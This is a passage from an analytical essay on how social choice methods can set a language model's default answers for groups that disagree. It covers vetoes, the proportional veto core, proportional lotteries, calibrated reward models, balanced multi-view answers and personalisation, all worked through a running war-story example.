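The main difficulty with a contested default is that the model must know which groups a user belongs to. An account might reveal that someone prefers short answers, but to protect group C this way, the company would have to record who has lived through a war or objects to violence on religious grounds. A new user would still get the shared default.

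### A test with opposed groups

Brodkey and colleagues give a simple example of real opposition. Two groups of equal size prefer opposite answers, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Every shared mix gives the population an average of one half, so an aggregation rule can only move utility from one group to the other. The same is true of A and C in the war story, whose utilities add up to 10 under every default.

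An experiment on opposed groups should use real people instead of personas, and should confirm that the groups rank the model's actual responses in opposite orders. Graphic violence and religious advice are better subjects than tone or length, because a well-written response can often satisfy two different tastes in style. To measure what the majority gives up, researchers would also need to compare the shared model with separate models trained for each group alone, because a comparison with the original model would hide that loss.

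To isolate the effect of maximin, researchers should compare it with a size-weighted average and Nash welfare, using the same annotators and group reward models for all three. Participants would also have to rate how well each response serves them. The researchers could then add a constant to one group's ratings and check whether maximin trains for a different group.

A study would need far more than 50 prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between two win rates near 50%, it would need more than 4,000 independent prompts for each model. It should also repeat the training several times, because the results in the mathematics test were so erratic, and report each group's results by topic as well as on average.

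## Can small groups be given a veto without stopping every decision?

Maximin requires utilities that can be compared across groups, and annotators' choices don't provide them. A veto needs only each group's ranking of the options, so if group C may strike out the war story it likes least, nobody has to work out whether C's 0 is worse than A's 5. But every group has some option it would like to strike out, and a company that grants all these vetoes may have nothing left to choose.

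### Unanimity and the concurrent majority

If everyone has a full veto, decisions must be unanimous. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed this for taxes in 1896. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) reports his argument that unanimity would guarantee that everyone benefits from a public good in line with what they pay for it. If a taxpayer expects a bridge to cost her more than it is worth to her, she votes no, and its supporters must lower her share or give up the bridge.

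The economist James Buchanan translated Wicksell's essay into English and developed the idea with Gordon Tullock in *The Calculus of Consent*. According to Econlib's *James M. Buchanan*, they found full unanimity unworkable in practice and considered looser versions, which they called "workable unanimity". One difficulty is that a taxpayer who would gain from the bridge can still refuse to agree until the others pay her share. The more people have to agree, the more of them can do this, and a general-purpose model may have a billion users.

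John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice president, wanted to give vetoes to groups instead of individuals. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, he argued that a numerical majority will use the government to exploit everyone else, so each major interest in society should be able to block laws that harm it. He called the agreement of all these interests a *concurrent majority*.

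Calhoun most wanted to protect slaveholding. He defended slavery as a positive good, and a veto for the Southern states would have stopped Congress from restricting it. Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population, but his scheme gave them no veto. This history shows that a veto protects only the groups somebody has recognised, and that it can protect an existing injustice as easily as a threatened minority. It doesn't refute the general worry about majorities.

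### What happens when nobody agrees?

A full veto favours whatever happens without an agreement, because any group that likes that outcome can refuse everything else. In a legislature, that outcome is usually the existing law. A model has to respond to every prompt, so the company must choose a fallback. The table shows four fallbacks for the war story, including the refusal that gives every group 2 points.

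| If nobody agrees, the model | Points for A, B, C | Defaults that every group prefers |
|---|---|---|
| refuses to write about war | 2, 2, 2 | *q* and *r* |
| describes only the aftermath (*r*) | 5, 6, 5 | none |
| writes one of the four versions at random | 5.5, 5, 4.5 | none |
| describes everything in full detail (*p*) | 10, 4, 0 | none |

The groups can agree on a change only when the fallback is bad for all of them. Even if the fallback is a refusal, they would still have to agree on *q* or *r*. C could hold out for *r*, because it would lose only one point if the model refused instead of writing *q*, while A would lose five.

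Choosing the aftermath version as the fallback settles the question before anyone votes, even though it looks neutral. The model as it was before this training isn't a neutral fallback either, because its habits come from text that the groups never agreed on. Under a full veto, then, the company makes most of the decision when it picks the fallback.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

A limited veto can always produce a decision. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes a procedure that the economist Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter proposes one option and the status quo is added to the list, so there is one more option than there are voters. Each voter in turn then strikes out the remaining option they like least. The last option left wins, and it is never any voter's worst option.

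Suppose groups A, B and C each have one veto over the four war stories, so C has as many vetoes as a group six times its size. The result can depend on the order in which the groups use their vetoes. In five of the six possible orders, *q* wins. If A goes first, B second and C last, they strike out *s*, *p* and *q* in turn, and *r* wins.

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin made veto power depend on size. With *m* options and *n* voters, a coalition of *k* voters can veto

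⌈*m* × *k*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the largest whole number below the coalition's proportional share of the options. Without the subtraction, all the voters together could veto everything.

A coalition *blocks* an option *x* if there is a set of options that all its members prefer to *x*, and the coalition has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The *proportional veto core* consists of the options that no coalition blocks. Moulin proved that the core is never empty. He also showed that any rule based only on coalition size must keep every option in this core if it guarantees a winner.

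In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, 60 people rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The 40 have one veto, since 3 × 0.4 is 1.2, and they use it against *a*. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so the core contains only *b*. Whether this is a good result depends on the decision. It may be fine for choosing a meeting time, since most people can probably attend *b*, but a prime minister whom 60% of the public opposed would struggle to govern.

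*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. The test counts *x* and every option that at least one member of the coalition ranks below *x*. The coalition blocks *x* if the counted options are a smaller share of all the options than the coalition is of the voters. The table applies this test to the war story.

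| Coalition | Share of users | Target | Listed options | Share of options | Does it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | *p* | *p* | 25% | no |
| B and C | 40% | *p* | *p*, *s* | 50% | no |
| A | 60% | *q* | *q*, *r*, *s* | 75% | no |
| A | 60% | *r* | *r*, *s* | 50% | yes |
| A | 60% | *s* | *s* | 25% | yes |

No other coalition can block *p* or *q*, so the core is {*p*, *q*}. C would need more than 25% of the users to block *p* by itself. B and C both prefer *q* and *r* to *p*, but they disagree about *s*, so they would need more than 50% to strike out both *p* and *s*. C would be better protected if the company dropped *s*, C's own favourite, from the list. With three options left, B and C's 40% would be enough to block *p*, and only *q*, which C prefers to *p*, would remain.

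The core can contain many options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if many voters rank a few options at random, the core contains half the options on average. To choose a single winner, they propose *veto by consumption*, in which all voters eat away at their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same speed. In the war story, A and B start on *s* while C starts on *p*. Once *s* is gone, B joins C on *p* and A moves to *r*, then to *q*. When B and C finish *p*, two-thirds of *q* is left, so *q* wins. C gets 3 points instead of none, although it was too small to block anything on its own.

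### When a model can write endless answers

The more options there are, the more a group can veto. If group C has a tenth of the voters, it can veto none of 10 options, one of 11, 9 of 100 and 99 of 1,000. Elections rarely have that many candidates, but a language model can write thousands of answers to the same prompt.

A longer list alone doesn't help C, though. If 250 of the 1,000 stories were as gory as *p*, C could strike out only 99 of them. C can keep out all such stories by itself only if they make up less than a tenth of the list.

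Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore measure options by how likely the model is to write them. Let μ(*S*) be the probability that a randomly drawn answer belongs to the set *S*. A coalition *T* blocks *x* if all its members prefer every answer in *S* to *x* and

μ(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

The slack ε makes blocking slightly harder. Without it, the core could be empty when there are infinitely many answers. For example, if everyone preferred each answer in an endless series to the one before, all the voters together would block every answer in favour of the next. With the slack, a randomly drawn answer has at least an ε chance of being in the core. The drawback is that a group with a share ε or less of the voters can't block anything.

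Their method for finding an answer in this core is simple:

1. Draw a large number of candidate answers from the model.
2. Pick a voter at random, ask which remaining answer she likes least, and remove it.
3. Repeat the second step until one answer is left.

No group of sampled voters can block the surviving answer. Each voter removed an answer while the survivor was still available, so she liked the removed answer less. The answers a group's members removed therefore can't be among those they all prefer to the survivor, which leaves too few answers for the group to block it. The rest of the proof shows that the sampled voters and answers are similar enough to the full population and the model's full range of answers for the result to carry over.

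For the method to succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

(8/ε²) · log[(32/(ε²δ)) · log(32/(ε²δ))]

answers and to ask about as many questions. The number of users doesn't appear in this formula, so a model with a billion users needs no more questions than one with a million. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 48,000. But nobody can pick the worst of 48,000 stories, and replacing each question with a series of pairwise comparisons would take more than a billion comparisons in total. In practice, a company would have to predict most of the choices with a reward model.

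Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose voters are evenly split between two answers and the model writes one slightly more often than the other. The core depends on which answer is more common, and finding out takes on the order of 1/ε² draws, as it would to detect a slightly biased coin. Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the number of draws. Producing a suitable answer takes far fewer draws than identifying it. With the same 5% settings, about 60 draws are enough to include one.

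They also tested voting rules on simulated opinions. For each of six political topics, the language model gpt-5-mini played 100 invented people, writing a statement for each and then ranking all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule picked one statement from a sample of 20, using the rankings of 20 of the people. The researchers calculated the smallest ε at which no coalition of the full 100 people could block that statement. The table gives the averages for three topics in percent; lower is better.

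| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Schulze (picks a Condorcet winner if there is one) | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.28 |
| New statement by a language model shown the rankings | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.72 |

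Veto by consumption was bound to do well on this measure, but it is encouraging that it needed only 20 people and 20 statements, far fewer than the worst-case formula requires. However, even a random statement scored about 1% or less on every topic except abortion, so the other topics are little help in judging which rule protects minorities best. All the opinions also came from one model, and real people may disagree more sharply.

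Statements that a language model wrote from scratch did worse than Schulze's choices on four of the six topics, even when the model saw the rankings. They did much worse when all the invented voters were conservatives. With these voters, the statements' average ε on abortion was between 11% and 28%, depending on what the model knew about the voters, compared with 18% for a random statement and 0.1% for veto by consumption. A company can't rely on a model to write something everyone can accept, because the statement may suit a different population.

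### Who decides what is on the list?

In this version of the core, the size a group needs to block an output depends on how often the model produces each kind of output. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. If the minority has more than 1% of the voters, it can block the insults. Under Schulze's rule, by contrast, an insult wins if a slight majority prefers it to the neutral summaries.

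The war story shows how far this dependence goes. The table gives the core, without any slack, for different mixes of candidate stories.

| Share of *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* among the candidates | Core |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | *p*, *q* |
| 5%, 45%, 40%, 10% | *q* |
| 5%, 8%, 27%, 60% | *q*, *r* |
| 60%, 30%, 0%, 10% | *p* |

A company could get any of these cores, depending on how cautious its model is about violence. If the model writes *p* more than 40% of the time, for example, A can block everything else. The company could also get the mix in the last row by picking a user at random and writing the story she would like best, which sounds more democratic. Chooi and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling and use it in their experiments. But if more than half of the users share the same favourite, it also makes up more than half of the candidates, and the majority can block everything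 else. A skewed sample of annotators would distort the result by changing both the candidates and the voters.

It would be safer to draw candidates from a source that doesn't depend on group size, such as a model instructed to cover a wide range of treatments. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a wide range, and should publish the mix of candidates, since it can matter as much as the votes.

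### Trading majority power against minority protection

A company could take the weights of options from the voters instead of from a model. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, study a rule that gives each voter *k* approvals and *k* vetoes. An option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it among their top *k*. Voters then use their vetoes one at a time, and each veto takes a point from the voter's lowest-ranked remaining option. An option with no points left drops out when a voter vetoes it.

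The setting *k* determines how large a minority must be to veto options. If a group's members all rank the same *j* options last, none of those options can win when the group's share of the voters is larger than *j*/*k*. When *k* equals the number of options, the possible winners are the proportional veto core.

To measure how much everyone else loses, Kizilkaya and Kempe treat voters and options as points in space, with each voter ranking nearer options higher. The *metric distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the winner's total distance from all voters to the smallest such total for any option. No rule without randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3. With *m* options, their rule guarantees a ratio of at most 2 × min(*k* + 1, *m*) − 1. The table shows what happens in the war story.

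| *k* | Starting weights of *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* | Possible winners | Metric distortion, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 30%, 0%, 10% | *p* | 3 |
| 2 | 30%, 45%, 20%, 5% | *q* | 5 |
| 3 | 30%, 33%, 33%, 3% | *q* | 7 |
| 4 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | *p*, *q* | 7 |

*p* returns at *k* = 4, the setting with the strongest guarantee. At *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, *s* has very little weight, so B and C can block *p* even though they disagree about *s*. At *k* = 4, *s* weighs as much as any other option, and their disagreement prevents them from blocking *p*. The guarantee is only a minimum, so a company that raised *k* to help C could hurt C instead.

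Long lists make the trade-off worse. With 1,000 options, the full proportional veto gives C 99 vetoes but has a worst-case distortion of 1,999. Kizilkaya and Kempe also looked at the distance of the worst-placed voter. The guaranteed ratio on this measure is 3 at every value of *k*, so stronger vetoes don't improve it.

Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, fixes a problem at the majority end of the scale. When only first places count, an option can tie for the win even if every voter ranks the same other option above it. If one voter ranks four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and another ranks them *d*, *b*, *c*, *a*, all four tie, including *c*, which both voters rank below *b*. Rossi's method, regularising, adds a small amount to every option's weight, so that *b*, the second choice of both voters, wins alone. The worst-case distortion rises above 3 if this addition is fixed, but not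 if it shrinks as the number of voters grows.

Larger additions push the rule towards the proportional veto core. They also made central candidates more likely to win in Rossi's 500 simulated elections, where voters formed four clusters. He also considers weights based on points that fall by a fixed fraction with each rank. If the points halve each time, the distortion stays below 5 however many options there are. But *p* is the favourite of 60% of users, so it would then always have at least 30% of the weight, and C could never block it alone.

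### Vetoes over a set of guidelines

Companies usually adopt many guidelines together, and a group might put up with one it dislikes but not with ten. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, extend the proportional veto to sets of options. If a company must choose 10 of 100 proposed guidelines and a tenth of the voters all rank the same nine last, it must leave out all nine. A set that satisfies every such claim always exists, and the company can find one by picking a winner from the single-option core, removing it from the list and repeating.

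Checking a set that somebody else has chosen is harder. Aziz and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. An outside auditor would therefore find it easier to check that the company followed an approved procedure than to test the finished document.

Members of real groups also disagree with each other. Members of C who have lived through a war may have different worst options from members who object on religious grounds. Kizilkaya and Kempe acknowledge that minorities rarely agree as fully as their guarantee requires. Micha and Kizilkaya offer a partial solution for rankings, where a veto limits how high an option can be placed. If a few options outside a set disrupt a group's agreement about that set, each one weakens the group's guarantee by at most one place in the ranking.

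### Bland answers and very small groups

An option can survive every veto even if nobody likes it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four options. The voters approve of {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} and {*c*, *d*}. If each ranks *a* third, they veto *d*, *c* and *b* respectively, and the core contains only *a*, which none of them approves of. A model's answer about taxes could win in the same way if it had almost no content.

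Their alternative depends on how many options each voter finds acceptable. If a group makes up more than a tenth of the voters and each member accepts at least 90% of the options, the winning option must be acceptable to at least one member. This protects people who object only to extreme gore better than it protects people who reject nearly every war story.

Another remedy is to eliminate every option outside the veto core and then choose the remaining option with the most support. Chooi and colleagues suggest measuring support by Borda score. In the war story, that gives *q*, whereas choosing the highest average utility would give *p*. This remedy makes a bland result less likely, but it can't help if every candidate is bland, for example if all the candidate answers about taxes are evasive.

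Very small groups are harder to protect. A group with 0.1% of users can block a kind of answer only if that kind, together with any the group considers worse, makes up less than 0.1% of what the model writes. The slack must also be below 0.1%, which requires more than 180 million candidate answers under the formula of Chooi and colleagues. A proportional veto might therefore protect a tiny minority from a rare insult, but not from a kind of answer the model gives often.

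### Rights as fixed vetoes

A right, by contrast, gives a person control over a particular matter however many people disagree. For example, each person could veto the model revealing her medical history. One person in a billion would have the same protection as a majority, and nobody would have to define a group or compare utilities. OpenAI's hard rules have a similar effect when they protect people from harm, since neither users nor developers can override them.

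Rights also limit what other people can veto. Suppose a user asks how to leave her religion, and a tenth of all users rank every helpful answer last because they believe nobody should leave. If helpful answers are rare among the candidates, these users can block them, even though the decision is hers. The proportional veto uses only rankings, which don't distinguish wanting to avoid something from wanting to stop others from having it.

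In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that this conflict is fundamental, using the example of a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man has the right to decide only whether he himself reads it, the lewd man reads the book. But both men would prefer the prude to read it, so together they would block the outcome that their own rights produce.

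The philosopher Robert Nozick answered Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by arguing that people's rights settle some matters first, and collective preferences then decide among the possibilities that remain. A company could likewise remove answers that violate a right, and guarantee those that a right requires, before it counts any vetoes.

A rule that protects small groups by giving them rights would still have to decide which objections deserve one. People who want to block insults against their own religion and people who want to stop others from leaving it are both objecting to what someone else may read. The first group has a stronger claim because the insults are about its members, but a ranking of preferences can't show this. Rights also don't settle the war story, because A's wish for realism and C's wish to avoid violence both concern what they read themselves. C could have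 a right to a setting that turns violence off, but a right to choose the default for everyone would give a tenth of the users control over what the rest see first.

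## Can one model divide its answers among groups by size?

A veto procedure selects one story for everyone, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A company could therefore have the model write each group's favourite story in proportion to the group's size, with *p* in 60% of answers, *q* in 30% and *s* in 10%. Social choice theorists call this rule *random dictatorship* because it is equivalent to picking one user at random for each request and writing that user's favourite story.

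### What a tenth of the answers is worth

The table gives each group's average utility from a fixed answer or a mix.

| How the model answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *p* | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Always *q* | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Random dictatorship: *p* 60%, *q* 30%, *s* 10% | 8.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| *p* 37%, *q* 63% | 8.1 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

Random dictatorship helps C if the alternative is *p* every time, but C would do better with the compromise *q*. The rule assigns each group a share of the answers but doesn't match those answers to the group's members. Of every 1,000 requests, 100 come from C and 100 produce a story without violence, but only 10 of those stories reach a member of C. Sixty of C's requests produce the fully detailed version. C would prefer the lottery to a fixed *q* only if *q* were worth less than about 1.4 points to it.

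The last row shows that the rule can also waste utility. A mix of only *p* and *q* gives A and C the same averages and B 1.1 points more. Random dictatorship doesn't produce this mix because it uses only first choices, and so ignores that *q* is A's second choice.

Using only first choices also has advantages. The rule doesn't need utilities, and users can't gain by lying, because naming a false favourite only makes the true one less likely. The mix of answers also changes gradually as opinion shifts. If support for one of two answers rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, majority rule switches every answer, while random dictatorship changes two in a thousand.

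### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, turn the idea into an axiom called *population-proportional alignment*. Let *w*(*y*) be the share of people whose favourite is *y*, and *π*(*y*) the probability that the model gives it. The axiom requires

*π*(*y*) / *w*(*y*) ≥ *α*

for every *y* that is somebody's favourite, with *α* above zero. The lowest of these ratios is the model's proportionality score. Random dictatorship scores 1. Reward maximisation and Nash learning can both score 0, because each may give a single answer every time.

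But pooled comparisons don't determine *w*. Suppose C's members instead liked the aftermath version best and ranked the four stories *r*, *s*, *q*, *p*, and a sixth of A's members swapped their last two choices. Annotators would still split in the same proportions on every pair of stories. Yet under random dictatorship, *r* would now appear in a tenth of the answers and *s* in none. Kim and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no method can carry out random dictatorship from pooled comparisons alone.

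The comparisons do put a ceiling on each group's size. Everyone whose favourite is *y* prefers it to every rival, so the group can't be larger than *y*'s support in its worst contest:

*u*(*y*) = the lowest value of *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) over all rivals *z*.

In the war story, *p* never gets less than 60%, *q* gets 40% against *p*, *r* gets 10% against *q*, and *s* gets 10% against everything. Kim and colleagues then set each answer's probability in proportion to its ceiling:

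*π*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) / (sum of all the ceilings).

The ceilings add up to 1.2, so the model writes *p* 50% of the time, *q* 33%, and *r* and *s* 8% each. The proportionality score cannot fall below one divided by that sum, here 0.83. A company can calculate this floor without knowing the true group sizes. The groups' average utilities are 7.8, 5.1 and 2.3, so C does slightly better than under random dictatorship, but still worse than with *q*. An answer that everyone ranks below some other answer has a ceiling of zero, so the model never writes it.

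The floor is weaker when there are many possible answers. With *M* answers, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee a score above 2/*M* in every population. If every pair splits annotators 50–50, some answer must get a probability of 1/*M* or less, and that answer could be the favourite of half the population while the other half ranks it last. The best possible guarantee is half of a proportional share with four stories, and 0.2% of one with 1,000.

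Rewording an answer also distorts the formula. If the model wrote *p* in two nearly identical versions and everyone split evenly between them, each would have a ceiling of 0.5, and *p*'s combined probability would rise from 50% to 62.5%. With ten versions, it would reach 89%. So a company would have to group equivalent answers before applying the formula.

The formula does limit what a group can gain by lying about its lower preferences. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 45% of people favour an option that narrowly loses under Borda. If they falsely rank the winner last, their option wins outright. Under the ceiling formula, the same lie raises their option's probability from 36% to 45%, which is the group's true share. In general, a group can't raise its favourite's probability above the midpoint between its true share and 100%.

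### Proportionality against majority rule

No rule can satisfy the axiom, even weakly, and also always choose a Condorcet winner. Suppose there are only two stories, *p* and *q*, and 60% of users prefer *p*. A rule that always chooses Condorcet winners must choose *p* every time. The other 40% then get *q* with probability zero, which is less than any positive fraction of their share.

Kim and colleagues therefore add a dial, *b*, that lets a developer choose a point between the two:

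*π*(*y*) ∝ *u*(*y*) · e^(*b* · *u*(*y*)).

At *b* = 0 this is the ceiling formula. As *b* grows, the share of the answer with the highest ceiling approaches 100%, and that answer is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. In the war story, *b* = 10 would give *p* about 92% of the answers and *s* about 0.1%.

The study tested the dial on four tasks. One used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and for the other three the researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters. In one of those three, the simulated evaluators had favourite colours. In the other two, 80% of the evaluators wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted another. The choice was between answers for a schoolchild and answers for a PhD student in one task, and between friendly and unfriendly answers in the other. Each cell gives the win rate and then the proportionality score. The win rate is against a randomly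 chosen film in the first row and against the untrained model's answers in the other rows.

| Task | Most proportional setting | Most majoritarian setting | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.78, 0 | 0.78, 0 |
| Colours | 0.62, 0.09 | 0.84, 0.0003 | 0.86, 0 |
| Schoolchild or PhD student | 0.76, 0.14 | 0.76, 0.13 | 0.77, 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.36 | 0.85, 0.38 |

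The film results follow the theory. Proportionality lowers the win rate by 18 percentage points, and even then the worst-served group gets only about half of its share. The gains are much smaller on language models. With two kinds of answer, the formula should reproduce the 80–20 split exactly, yet in the third row one group got only a seventh of its share, barely more than under standard training. The shortfall must come from the training or the measurement. GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited, and Kim and colleagues say its errors blurred the dial's effect. They add that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem. Their method, they report, needs about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO. They describe these experiments as initial evidence that the method scales.

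### Several reward models in place of one

A company could also try to reproduce the disagreement in every comparison, instead of estimating favourites. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every two responses, the combined weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The company trains a separate language model for each reward model, and can then answer each request with one of these language models, picked at random according to the weights.

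The number of reward models needed depends on the error the company will accept, not on the number of annotators. For an average squared error of *ε*, on the order of 1/*ε* models are enough. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, so the researchers add reward models one at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones did not reproduce.

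They trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets and compared them with an ideal single model that always sides with the majority. Two to four reward models were enough to match the annotators' splits more closely than this ideal model, and the gains tapered off at around six. The ideal model is fairly easy to beat on this measure, since a model that always sides with the majority can't reproduce a 60–40 split.

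Calibration doesn't guarantee that any group gets its favourite response in proportion to its size. The two war-story populations produce identical comparisons, so a set that matches either one is perfectly calibrated. Such a set might write *r* for a tenth of requests and never write *s*. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show how often each response comes first among three or more.

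They also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, without losing much calibration. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but the disagreement rate measures how unusual a preference is, which has little to do with whether it is dangerous. The method could therefore exclude C, whose members only want a story without violence. On a random pair of war stories, C's ranking disagrees with a randomly chosen user's 80% of the time, while A's disagrees 20% of the time, the lowest possible rate. If the company removed every reward model with more than three times the lowest rate, it would remove C's.

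### Objections to answering by lottery

Under a lottery, two people who send the same prompt may get different answers for no reason that either could accept as relevant. This hardly matters for a short story, since stories vary anyway. But if a believer and her brother both ask whether they may miss Friday prayers, and one gets a scholar's ruling while the other gets advice on rescheduling, they may reasonably wonder which answer the company stands behind. A lottery also makes the model somewhat less predictable, and OpenAI gave predictability as a reason for having defaults.

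The case against proportional answers is clearer for questions of fact, because the size of a group is no evidence that it is right. If a tenth of users believed that vaccines cause autism, one user in ten would get that answer from a proportional model. In safety cases, choosing answers at random fails because users can ask again. An answer that appears a tenth of the time has about a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 22 attempts. Giving out dangerous instructions only a tenth of the time would therefore inconvenience a determined user but not stop him.

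A company can avoid both problems by removing false and dangerous answers before sampling from the rest, but someone then has to decide which disagreements are about facts. Halpern and colleagues doubt that calibration suits highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They think sampling is most useful for creative work, such as writing stories. The war story is therefore the kind of case that suits a lottery, but even there C would be better off with *q*.

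### Several views in one answer

For political questions, the company can have its model set out several positions in the same answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, provide data for comparing this with a lottery. They asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues. The prompts were adapted from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 wrote one answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about the trade-offs. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and its last row averages the two one-sided answers.

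| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Coin flip between the one-sided answers | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The balanced answer scores higher with both sides than a coin flip between the one-sided answers. Changing the odds wouldn't help, because the two sides' scores add up to 1.22 for any mix of the one-sided answers and to 1.37 for the balanced one. With each side, the balanced answer scores only 0.06 lower than an answer written entirely from that side's perspective.

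These are averages, and some issues divide people more. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the answer that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." The study divided people into two sides on each issue, so it can't show whether a third position held by a tenth of the population would get a paragraph.

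When one answer covers several positions, choosing which to include is another problem of proportional shares, except that the model divides space in the answer instead of probability. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* proposes *simulation-augmented generation*, or SAGE, for questions about what people ought to do or think. The model selects a reference population, asks simulated members of it for their views, and combines these into an answer that discloses whom it consulted. The argument for SAGE is that, where no answer is correct, the main danger is a model that steers people towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. Users may be able to change the reference population, but the model's selection is still the default for those who don't.

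A model can't consult thousands of simulated people for every question, so Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, work out how to choose a small proportional set. With *n* people and *k* places, their procedure works as follows:

1. Give each person a budget of 1 and set the price of a place at *n*/*k*.
2. Start with a very high standard for approving a view, and gradually lower it.
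3. When the people who approve of an unchosen view can jointly afford the price, add the view and charge them for it.
4. Stop when all *k* places are full.

A tenth of the population is large enough to claim one of ten places on its own, but if there are only five, it has to share one with people whose views are close enough. The number of people to simulate needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population, and the researchers suggest about 1,000 simulations and ten places as an example. On political questions and personal advice, the procedure met their standard of proportionality more often than random selection or ordinary clustering. But they measured this against the simulated people, and they leave writing the final answer to future work, so a summary could still reduce C's place to half a sentence.

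Developers can also train a model to give several views directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that teaches even relatively small models to set out a range of defensible positions. But there is little evidence that such answers serve small groups. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) found only four that met their criteria for testing coverage of a range of views, and none of them examined particular countries or subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that an answer can contain many views that nobody in the relevant population holds.

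### Giving each user a different answer

The most direct way to avoid a wasteful lottery is to give each group its own favourite. If the model knew who was asking for the war story, A would get 10 points, B 7 and C 10, an average of 9.1. No shared default averages more than 7.2, so personalisation would raise the average here more than any change of aggregation rule.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training does most harm to users who are in the minority on tone, length and formality at once, and that a personalised model can serve them without making the majority worse off. The paper cites a benchmark on which personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30%. It also argues that the computing demands are manageable, since one system can run thousands of small user-specific additions to a model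 on a single graphics processor.

Gârbacea responds to the worry that shared standards would disappear by proposing *bounded* personalisation. A model can freely adapt its style, tone and level of detail to the user. Personalising answers on value-laden topics requires safeguards such as transparency and user control. Standards for factual accuracy, safety and content that harms other people stay the same for everyone. These limits seem sensible, but they leave much of the original dispute unresolved. Taxes and euthanasia are value-laden topics, and tailoring answers on them to each user could confirm what she already believes and leave people with less common ground for public debate. The limits also have to be the same for all users. Gârbacea wants people to set them through open deliberation and to be able to contest them, which requires another collective decision.

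Privacy is a problem even if the company never records who has lived through a war. Gârbacea notes that a system can infer health, political views and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences, so a user may reveal more than she intends. If the company uses group labels to avoid building individual profiles, it may misjudge what each group prefers. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose an option. A model that swaps these figures still matches the overall 50–50 split but misrepresents both groups.

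New users, people without accounts and those who never change a setting give the model little or nothing to adapt to. Gârbacea treats new users as an engineering problem and suggests that a model should ask for clarification or behave conservatively when it is unsure. A model can easily ask how graphic a story should be, but it can't ask about every feature of every answer. Behaving conservatively could mean leaving out violence, as C would like, or writing the story most users expect.

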